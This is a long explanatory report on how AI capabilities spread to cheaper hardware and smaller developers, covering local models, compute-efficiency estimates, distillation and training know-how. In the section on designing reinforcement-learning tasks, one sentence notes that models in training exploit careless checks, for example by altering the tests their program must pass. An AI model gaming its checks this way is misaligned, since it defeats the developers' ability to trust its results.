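Programmers have also found ways around both formulas. TurboFieldfare, a Mac program, keeps only about 2 GB of a 26-billion-weight model in memory and fetches experts from the laptop's storage as needed. Its developer measured 5.5 to 6.8 tokens a second on a MacBook Air with 8 GB of memory. Muse Glimmer comes with a small helper model that drafts several tokens at once, which the main model checks in a single pass. Meta reports 233 tokens a second with the helper on an RTX 5090, about three times the speed without it.

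### Gaming cards: six to twelve months behind

In a 2025 study, Epoch AI measured how far the best model that fits on one gaming card trails the best model overall. It counted only models with up to 28 billion weights while the RTX 4090 was Nvidia's top card, and up to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. For each of four measures, it fitted one straight line to the leading small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, then took the average distance between the lines.

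| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of many benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the Korean company LG that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74%.

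The four results are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index then included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits that warning, since users there ask their own questions and developers have no answer key to train towards. But voters also reward style, so the longer lag doesn't prove that small models are worse at the work itself. Small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year against the frontier's 80.

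Some of the study's choices make the lag look longer than it has to be. It excluded models that don't fit in the card's memory, although they can still run slowly. It also counted all the weights of mixture-of-experts models, which puts them at a disadvantage against dense models of the same total size. Its assumption of an 8,000-token text makes the lag look shorter, because a card that must hold a longer document only has room for a smaller model.

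### Two years on the same laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* holds the hardware nearly constant instead. From May 2024 to May 2026, the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory, and its memory bandwidth rose by about half. For each of five dates, the article selects the highest-scoring open-weight model that fit in this memory and generated at least five tokens a second.

| Date | Model | Intelligence Index |
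|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

One person compiled these scores, which Artificial Analysis measured on full-precision models in data centres. The compressed V4 Flash would probably score a few points below 47 on a laptop. The March 2025 entry also breaks the article's rule, since Qwen 2.5 72B still fitted and scored higher. Neither problem is nearly large enough to account for the 37-point rise.

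The article's description of this rise as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months has much weaker support, because a score of 40 on the index doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20. The article's forecast is also inconsistent with that rate. The forecast is a score of about 75 by May 2027, but doubling every 10.7 months from 47 would give 102 by then, roughly the top of the scale.

The runner-up in May 2026, Qwen3.6 27B, matters more for the spread of capabilities than the winner, V4 Flash. It scored 46, one point below V4 Flash, and needs less memory, only 15 GB at 4 bits. *The LLM Time Machine* (jhammant, 2026) found the same shift towards small models on another 128 GB MacBook. Between September 2024 and April 2026, the best local model shrank from 72 to 27 billion weights, while its MMLU-Pro score rose from 71 to 86 and its speed rose from 8 to 22 tokens a second. The next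 section discusses why small models have improved so much.

In spring 2026, the models that ran on consumer cards and laptops were about as far behind closed models as one would expect from Epoch AI's study. In April, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, level with GPT-5 on its medium setting, eight months after GPT-5's release. The leading closed models scored 15 points higher.

### The best home models of late 2026

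Three models that fit on a single graphics card, Muse Glimmer, Qwen 3.8 27B and Inkling 2 Mini, came out between August and November 2026. Meta reports that Glimmer solves 76% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, and that the older Qwen3.6 27B solves 77%. CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has more than 50 times as many weights as Qwen3.6 27B. The testers used different set-ups, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but the 27-billion-weight model is unlikely to be the better programmer. The benchmark probably no longer separates strong models well.

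AI Central describes Glimmer's result on Artificial Analysis's independent test of realistic office work as less favourable than Meta's own numbers. Inkling 2 Mini, which uses about 3 billion of its 26 billion weights per token, beats Qwen3.8 27B on most published coding benchmarks. However, Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test of real coding work, because it read the code but never edited a file.

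That failure is typical of small models working as agents, carrying out a series of steps with software tools. *Viability of local models for coding*, a programmer's account of trying several, describes small models that went in circles while reasoning and did as well or slightly better with reasoning switched off. It also reports that models not specifically trained to use tools often write commands that the surrounding software can't parse.

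Some apparent failures come from the tests. InsiderLLM gave a Qwen coding model a standard set of short programming problems, and it solved 61% of them, while Qwen3.6 27B solved 84%. Two-thirds of the coding model's failures were correct programs that the testing software couldn't run because the model had added an explanation at the end. The two models tied on another set of problems.

Some skilled people already prefer a local model. *Local AI by the gigabyte* (ailocal) reports that Sanfilippo told readers he was, for the first time, using the model on his own high-end Mac for serious work instead of Claude or ChatGPT. He was also writing the software that runs the model, so he was more forgiving of its flaws than most users would be. Local models can also match some newly discovered abilities of frontier models. A group of researchers had reported that frontier models, including GPT-6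 Astra, could read the raw weights of a small neural network and work out what it did. A day later Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about local models for years, reported that Qwen 3.8 27B could interpret such weights on his laptop. One example doesn't show that the model does this reliably, but it does show that an ability discovered in frontier models can turn up on a home computer within a day, in this case because the small model already had it and nobody had thought to test for it.

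### What the machines cost and who owns them

In 2025, Epoch AI described the RTX 5090 as costing under $2,500. By September 2026, the cheapest one in the United States cost $4,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general had risen by 35% in the three months before its autumn update. In November, laptops with 128 GB of memory cost $5,899 from Microsoft and $7,099 from Apple, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple's $2,899 MacBook PROLED hides a massive unified memory bottleneck* (2026).

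The cause is a shortage of memory chips. Manufacturers have moved production to the memory that AI data centres use, which earns them more. The contract price of ordinary memory rose by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, and forecasters expected another 58–63% in the second, according to Tom's Hardware's *The rise of local agentic computing faces a brutal reality* (2026). Larger home machines are still arriving, such as AMD's design with 192 GB of memory, which the company says can run a 300-billion-weight model. But home users now compete for the same chips with the companies that train and serve closed models in data centres.

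Few people own a machine that can hold a 27-billion-weight model in its graphics memory. In the games store Steam's November 2026 survey of its users' computers, 35% had 8 GB of graphics memory, 21% had 12 GB, 17% had 16 GB and 2.3% had 24 GB (ITHome, *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布*, 2026). A year earlier, 0.36% had an RTX 5090 (Lilly, *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey*, 2025).

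These percentages are rough. The share with 16 GB fell by nine points in a single month, too large a drop to come from gamers changing their cards. HotHardware's *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* suggests that the survey may count some ordinary system memory as graphics memory. The share with 24 GB had been 5.4% in October, so probably a few percent of gaming PCs can run the best one-card models at full speed. Owners of gaming PCs probably have better machines than the general public.

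Many more people can run models at slower speeds. About 37% of the surveyed machines had 32 GB of system memory. Recent ordinary PC memory delivers about 83 GB a second, which limits a dense 27-billion-weight model to six tokens a second. Qwen3.6 35B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active weights, takes up 19 GB and has a ceiling of around 50 tokens a second. Its real speed would be well below that, and it would be slow to read long documents. But it scored 43 on the Intelligence Index, one point above GPT-5 at its medium setting.

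Whether frontier capabilities quickly reach ordinary machines depends on what counts as ordinary. Within a year, a model running on a $5,000 graphics card can match a frontier score, but only one gamer in a few hundred owns such a card. Perhaps a third of gaming PCs can reach a similar score, at lower speed and with some loss of quality. Low ownership, like slow adoption, offers little protection against misuse, because one machine is enough. Running thousands of copies at once is different, and a later section on computing power covers it.

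### A Fable 5-level model on a 16 GB laptop

In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder forecasts that in early 2029 an ordinary MacBook Air with 16 GB of memory will run an open-weight model that matches the benchmark scores of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. He extends the trend in benchmark scores for models of each size, and assumes that open models generally lag closed ones by about four months and that laptops don't improve. He expects equal performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

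The date can be checked by estimating how much a model would have to shrink to fit on a laptop. A 16 GB laptop can't give all its memory to a model. Engadget's *RAM prices are crazy high* (2026) tested a Dell laptop with 8 GB and found that Windows had committed 6.4 GB, or 80%, right after starting. If Windows also takes 6.4 GB on a 16 GB laptop and the KV cache takes 3 GB, there is room for about 12 billion weights at 4 bits. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models. A forum post, *Claude Mythos 3 Capabilities and Additions*, presumes about 10 trillion weights for the Mythos class. A model that size would have to shrink more than 800-fold, or almost ten halvings.

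One published estimate of the pace is the "densing law", which a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* derived from 51 open models. It estimates that the number of weights needed for a given performance halved about every three and a half months, according to a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). The table shows when a 12-billion-weight model would match Fable 5, for two assumed starting sizes in June 2026. The 2 trillion figure is included only to show how much the answer depends on the starting size.

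| Weights halve every | From 10 trillion | From 2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | Spring 2029 | Summer 2028 |
| 5 months | Summer 2030 | Summer 2029 |
| 7 months | Early 2032 | Autumn 2030 |

Pateder's date is therefore plausible if the fastest measured pace continues for almost three years. One recent comparison gives some support for that pace. In August 2025 gpt-oss-120b scored 33 with 117 billion weights, and eight months later Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 with less than a quarter as many, which implies that the number of weights needed for a given score halved at least every four months. But that is only one pair of models, and the study tested its 51 models on only five tests, mostly of school and university knowledge, mathematics and short programs. The talk summary itself cautions that the pattern does not predict the timing of future models or of progress on long coding tasks.

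The forecast could be wrong for several reasons. A 6 GB file can hold only a limited number of facts, and DeepSeek concedes that V4 Flash trails V4 Pro on pure knowledge and on the most complex agent work, although a model that can search the web needs to remember less. Long tasks also fill the KV cache, which is a serious problem because Pateder himself sees Fable 5's advantage in heavy software engineering and notices little difference in everyday questions. Small laptops are slow, too. In a benchmark cited by Engadget, a 7-billion-weight model generated about 24 tokens a second on Apple's basic M4 chip. At that speed, 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 70 minutes.

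The memory shortage makes Pateder's assumption about hardware, which he calls conservative, less safe. Dell and Apple both brought back 8 GB laptops in 2026, and the market researcher TrendForce expects manufacturers to cut memory again in 2027. ConsumerAffairs' *AI boom is creating a chip shortage* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that consumers will keep their computers about 20% longer. The chairman of the memory maker SK Group expects the shortage to last through 2030. The financial firm BNK, however, predicts a sharp fall in prices in mid-2027, according to UNIAN's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026). If SK is right, a 16 GB laptop may be better than average in 2029.

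## Why matching a known capability gets cheaper

In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this case to introduce a general pattern, in which the first model to reach a given level of ability needs a lot of computing and later models match it with much less. This is a large part of why abilities spread from a few rich companies to many others.

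### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. Money buys compute at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips, and compute turns into performance at a rate that depends on the quality of the training methods:

performance = fₐ(compute), where compute = fₕ(money)

Matching a known capability gets cheaper because the chips that developers use for AI have doubled in computation per dollar about every two years, and better methods achieve more with each operation.

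These improvements reduce the cost of reaching any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and increase the performance that any given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. The two effects always occur together, so an advance that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets the largest company build a better one.

In a simple version of the model, everyone's compute budget stays constant, everyone gets the improvements at once, and people can use only the models they train themselves. Suppose a frontier company can use 10²⁶ operations for training, a smaller company 10²⁵ and a research group 10²⁴, and the frontier company needs its whole budget to reach capability X today. If the compute needed for X falls by a factor of r each year, a follower with 1/g of the frontier company's compute can reach X after ln g ÷ ln r years.

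| Compute needed falls each year by | Smaller company waits | Research group waits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |

Cheaper chips shorten these waits for anyone with a fixed budget. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, the smaller company waits 19, 13 or 9 months.

By the time the smaller company reaches X, the frontier company can get ten times as much out of the same budget as when it first reached X, so it has already moved beyond X. In practice, it also spends more each year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the frontier company's compute grows fivefold a year while the smaller company's stays flat, the frontier company will have 250 times as much as the smaller company in two years. If the cost of matching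 a known capability falls sixfold a year, the smaller company would then need about three years to match what the frontier company first achieves at that point.

### How fast the compute needed falls

The three rates in the table come from three studies that measured different things.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all measuring how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or another standard collection. They fitted a formula in which a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, and better methods make each weight and token more effective every year. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a threefold fall per year. The study covers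 only pre-training, not later stages such as training a model to reason.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists similar rates, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold a year from the falling prices of open models. The second figure reflects the cost of running models, which can fall at a different pace from the cost of training them.

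The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on one scale of ability by combining 38 benchmarks, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and gaining that much ability through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much. But k rests on only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of four times a year and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

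The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published the highest estimate. For each of a dozen score levels on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed falls. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median level and about 60 in a weighted average. The yearly factor for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000.

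With such a spread, a few unusual models could drive the result. xAI's Grok 3 used an unusually large amount of compute, and about a week after its release Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched its score level with an estimated tenth as much, a gap too large to come from a week of improvement in training methods. When a reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the results, MIRI's author removed both. The weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the objection was mostly wrong.

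The method also scores reasoning models at their highest effort setting, so part of the training compute they appear to save is used on longer answers instead. In addition, developers have had more time to train newer models on questions like those in the tests. Comparing two models from one developer avoids some of these problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But Qwen3-30B-A3B is a reasoning model, so it too uses part of that saving on longer answers.

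The studies also differ on whether to include distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded those they could identify because they wanted to know what a developer's own compute achieves. MIRI included them because followers do use existing models to train new ones. MIRI's approach is therefore the better guide to how soon a capability will spread, though a lower rate suits a follower that has no stronger model to learn from. The data are too noisy to treat the difference between 6 and 16 as a measure of distillation's effect.

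Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and settles on an efficiency gain of about ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author, who also led both Ho studies, says his guess might change from day to day. He doubts that new algorithms account for most of the gain. At ten times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks much of the difference comes from better data, which developers now filter heavily and often generate with other models.

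Small models have also improved because developers now train them on far more data per weight. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training data to active weights in open-weight models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that recent models used about 20 times more data per weight than a well-known 2022 study recommended. Because training compute is roughly 6 × weights × tokens, a developer can halve a model's size and double its data with the same training compute. The smaller model then costs less to run and fits on cheaper machines. So part of the progress on home computers came from developers spending more to train small models, rather than from training becoming cheaper.

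### Why followers arrive sooner than the model predicts

The simple model predicts a lag of 10 to 25 months for a tenfold compute gap, but actual lags have been 2 to 10 months.

DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview and matched it on several tests, which seems too fast for falling compute needs alone to explain. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. To close a tenfold gap in 130 days, compute needs would have to fall more than 600-fold a year, far beyond any credible estimate. The figure for o1 is speculative, but even a threefold gap would require a fall of about 20-fold a year.

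One explanation is that followers' budgets grow too. If the frontier company and the smaller company both increase their compute fivefold a year, the smaller company's wait drops from 25, 15 or 10 months to 10, 8 or 6. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a weak guess that the compute gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed about the same, as it would if both grew at the same rate.

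The gap in total spending also overstates the gap for any one model. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, but AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than for the final training run. A follower can skip some experiments because it knows which ideas worked for the leader, but Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A training run may take about three months, so a follower that is four months behind must have started working on the same idea before the leader's release or very soon after it.

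Publishing weights matters most to people with little compute. In the example, if costs fall sixfold a year, the research group would have to wait 31 months to train its own model with capability X. If the smaller company publishes its weights, the group gets capability X after 15 months, on the same day as everyone else. The predicted wait for the poorest actor therefore holds only if nobody with more money publishes weights first.

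### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token at each point in a text. These probabilities give the student much more information than the text alone, because they include all the alternatives the teacher rated as plausible. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer weights. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. That 3% covers only the student's training, so the teacher's compute comes on top of it.

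Customers of a closed service usually can't see those full probabilities, but they can send it many questions, collect its written answers, discard the bad ones and train their own model on the rest. Most people now call this distillation as well.

DeepSeek published several distilled models alongside R1 in January 2025. It made them by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1, roughly four billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the distilled models' scores on two sets of maths problems (AIME and MATH) and on the science test GPQA.

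| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with far more weights in total than the 32-billion-weight student, which fits on one gaming graphics card. The student scored within three points of R1 on MATH and within ten on GPQA. The smallest student still solved most of the MATH problems but scored less than half as high as R1 on GPQA and the harder AIME problems.

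A team led from Stanford University went further with s1-32B in early 2025. It took another Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights and trained it on only 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model beat o1-preview on contest maths, though not on graduate-level science. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so they mostly taught the model to work through a problem at length before answering, using knowledge from training that Alibaba had already paid for. The low cost of such projects covers only the last step of training.

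Distillation teaches a student model its teacher's way of working, plus whatever knowledge the examples cover. A small model can still hold only a limited number of facts, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. To match leading reasoning models across many kinds of task, a developer probably also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. Distillation also requires access to a good teacher, which a closed developer can withhold, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos Preview.

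### The accusations of 2026

By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each had about 10,000 tokens, as Nathan Lambert suggests, the total would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used for its distilled Qwen models. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

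Anthropic competes with all three companies, and there is little independent evidence about who copied whom. One method compares the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI reports that such comparisons might suggest DeepSeek moved from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but it is unsure how much weight to give them. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's own models were trained on data from DeepSeek's. Models could also share phrases without deliberate copying, since AI models wrote much of the text now on the web.

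Even if the accusations are true, it's unclear how much of the short lag comes from copying. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer match broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Its evidence is indirect. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time, although the smaller model does much worse on some benchmarks.

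The waiting-time formula gives a rough estimate of how much such savings shorten the wait. Suppose compute needs fall sixfold a year and distillation cuts a follower's needs by another factor of three. With a constant budget, the smaller company in the example would then wait 8 months instead of 15. If its compute also grew fivefold a year, along with the frontier company's, it would wait 8 months without distillation and about 4 with it.

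Epoch AI also observed a four-month lag in 2026, but this is weak support for the calculation because other plausible inputs would give anything from two months to over a year. If the inputs are about right, distillation roughly halves the lag, and blocking it completely would add about four months. Lambert puts more weight on the followers' own reinforcement learning. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead and others work out what it did and copy it, with distillation speeding up the process.

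### Whether small models eventually suffice

In the simple model, the largest investor stays ahead as long as better performance is worth having. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further investment gained almost nothing and everyone else caught up.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar will happen to language models in general. They start from a formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, where C is training compute:

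loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Doubling the compute cuts the rest by only about 10%, so each further improvement takes much more compute than the one before.

They then compare two developers who both start with $1,000 and benefit equally as chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8. One keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the other's budget grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. Under these assumptions, the gap in loss between their models rises to about 0.20 after three years and four months, then shrinks. After ten years, the richer developer spends about $340 million on a model, and the gap is down to 0.09. In slides on the same argument, Thompson notes that both developing countries and cybercriminals would then have better tools.

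Under the same formula, the poorer developer's effective compute grows about fourfold a year and the richer one's fourteenfold, so the poorer developer takes longer and longer to reach each level the richer one has reached. It matches the richer developer's year-ten model only in year 19. Their models converge in loss even as the lag in years grows, so the argument works only if small differences in loss stop mattering.

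Small differences between models probably do matter for some purposes. When Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson convert loss into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap between models widens and then closes, as it does for loss. It closes more slowly on tasks that require several correct answers in a row, so a small gap can still matter for work that takes many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, while one that is 97% reliable finishes it about 5% of the time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also accept that reinforcement learning could change the picture, since it can teach models things that predicting human text does not. In contests between opponents, such as an attack on a defended network, a slight advantage can decide the result.

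Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same test, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best models at any price. When they compared models by number of weights instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from a later paper that all three co-wrote, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether better methods help small and large developers equally. Algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. But when the team switched individual improvements on and off in small models, the combined gain was less than tenfold.

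Their proposed explanation is that the most important improvements help more at larger scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. By their extrapolation, two such improvements, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with more compute more than those with less.

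This undermines the assumption that algorithms give both developers a 2.8-fold gain each year. If the poorer developer gained only 1.5-fold a year, an illustrative figure, the gap in loss after ten years would be about 0.25 instead of 0.09. The gap would still shrink eventually, but the richer developer would keep a substantial lead for much longer.

The scale effect is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³, a hundred thousand times more. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that help only at large scale. How much small developers can benefit from that progress depends partly on whether they can get such data, and the cheapest source is often a stronger model's answers.

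## Who knows how to train a frontier model

The waiting times in the last section assume that a follower who can pay for the compute also knows how to use it. If that know-how were scarce, cheaper chips would help only the organisations that already had it. It is scarcer for some parts of the work than for others, because some of it is recorded in documents and code and some exists only as skill.

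### Written knowledge and practised skill

Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store, copy and share it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge hasn't been put into words, and perhaps can't be, so documents alone can't pass it on. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes these definitions from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie and illustrates them with a case from Iran. Engineers there had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of the machines destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and that a trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The rule that technicians must wear gloves fits in one sentence, but it wasn't in the information the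 engineers had, and they probably took weeks to work it out.

Other skills are hard to explain even for people who have mastered them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell", and scholars still disagree about why. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that physics could fully explain how to ride a bicycle, but that people can't calculate fast enough to ride by the rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues instead that no list of if-then rules, however long, could capture such knowledge, because the factors involved vary continuously and affect one another.

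The know-how of training a large model includes both kinds.

| Part of the know-how | Kind | How it reaches other people |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Explicit | Papers, released models |
| Scaling laws (formulas for how performance grows with model size, data and compute) | Explicit | Papers |
| Training software | Explicit | Free code libraries |
| Keeping a large run going | Mostly tacit | Practice, colleagues, recently also manuals |
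| Choosing and mixing data | Explicit result, tacit judgement | Mostly stays inside companies |
| Designing reinforcement-learning tasks | Explicit result, tacit judgement | Mostly stays inside companies |

While a model trains, its developers watch the loss, which sometimes jumps suddenly. The cause may be bad data, a faulty chip, an unsuitable setting or a bug in the code that splits the model across many chips. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that published reports leave out such episodes and show only what worked. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, which draws on the same experience, Tunstall adds that most of the important decisions never reach the final paper.

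Data selection depends partly on secrecy. The final recipe, which lists the proportions of web text and code and the filters applied, could fit on a page, and a leak would make it public in a day. Choosing the recipe takes tacit judgement, because someone has to guess from small experiments which mix will help a much larger model. Designing reinforcement learning tasks also takes tacit judgement. Each task needs a problem, a working environment and an automatic check of the result, and models in training exploit careless checks, for instance by altering the tests that their program is supposed to pass. Foreseeing such exploits takes practice.

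People disagree about how much the secrets are worth. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models aren't far behind despite being trained with less compute and worse data. It also doubts that the data mixes open-weight developers withhold are very important. Gradient, an investment firm, thinks data is the part that doesn't spread. It argues that anyone can rent compute or read about a technique, but a million hours of a surgeon's or litigator's judgement, bought exclusively and never published, stays with the buyer. Both may be right about different abilities, because mathematics and programming have plenty of examples and answers that are easy to check, while law and medicine don't.

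### How GPT-3 spread

GPT-3, the model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI described in May 2020, is the best-documented example of training know-how spreading. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced how other organisations came to have models like it. He defines diffusion as an actor acquiring some product of AI research, such as a trained model, a dataset, code or an idea. This can happen in four ways:

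- The developer publishes the product.
- Others replicate a model, training the same design from scratch until it scores within 2% of the original.
- Others change a known method slightly and get something comparable or better, which Cottier calls incremental research.
- Two teams have the same idea independently.

He counts a model as GPT-3-like if it learned to predict text, uses all its weights for every token and took at least 10²³ operations to train. Of the nine models he studied in detail, including GPT-3, seven met this definition. The other two, Huawei's PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, were clearly weaker.

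Seven months after GPT-3, Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but it didn't describe Gopher publicly for another year. The first deliberate replication of GPT-3 with shared weights was Meta's OPT-175B. Meta released it in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, but researchers had to apply for access.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
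| All compute, with trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are rough estimates. Cottier's range for GPT-3's final run is $5 million to $33 million, and the last section's figure of $4.6 million is just below it. In both projects, roughly three-quarters of the compute went to preliminary experiments and failed attempts, where an experienced team can save the most.

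Cottier concludes that the cost of compute held other developers back most, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right engineering experience. Compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries in an average project, although salaries don't reflect how hard it was to find the people. Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the chips, data and engineers, but didn't realise how useful such a model would be, or how predictably scaling up would improve performance, until they saw OpenAI's results. Cottier guesses that without the published papers, nobody else would have found this out for another six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

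Documents mattered less to experienced teams. Developers in all his case studies published their designs and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the size of each update to the model). Knowing the hyperparameters saves perhaps 8% of the compute that a replication needs. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only about two weeks.

Money can also replace some skill. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, a developer would have needed the talent and hardware of one of the top three to seven labs to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, it could have afforded more failures and less efficient training, and would have needed only about four people with two years of relevant full-time experience between them. Cottier (2022), in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, attributes the falling cost of replication to chips that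 deliver more computing power per dollar and to the growing amount of published information and free software.

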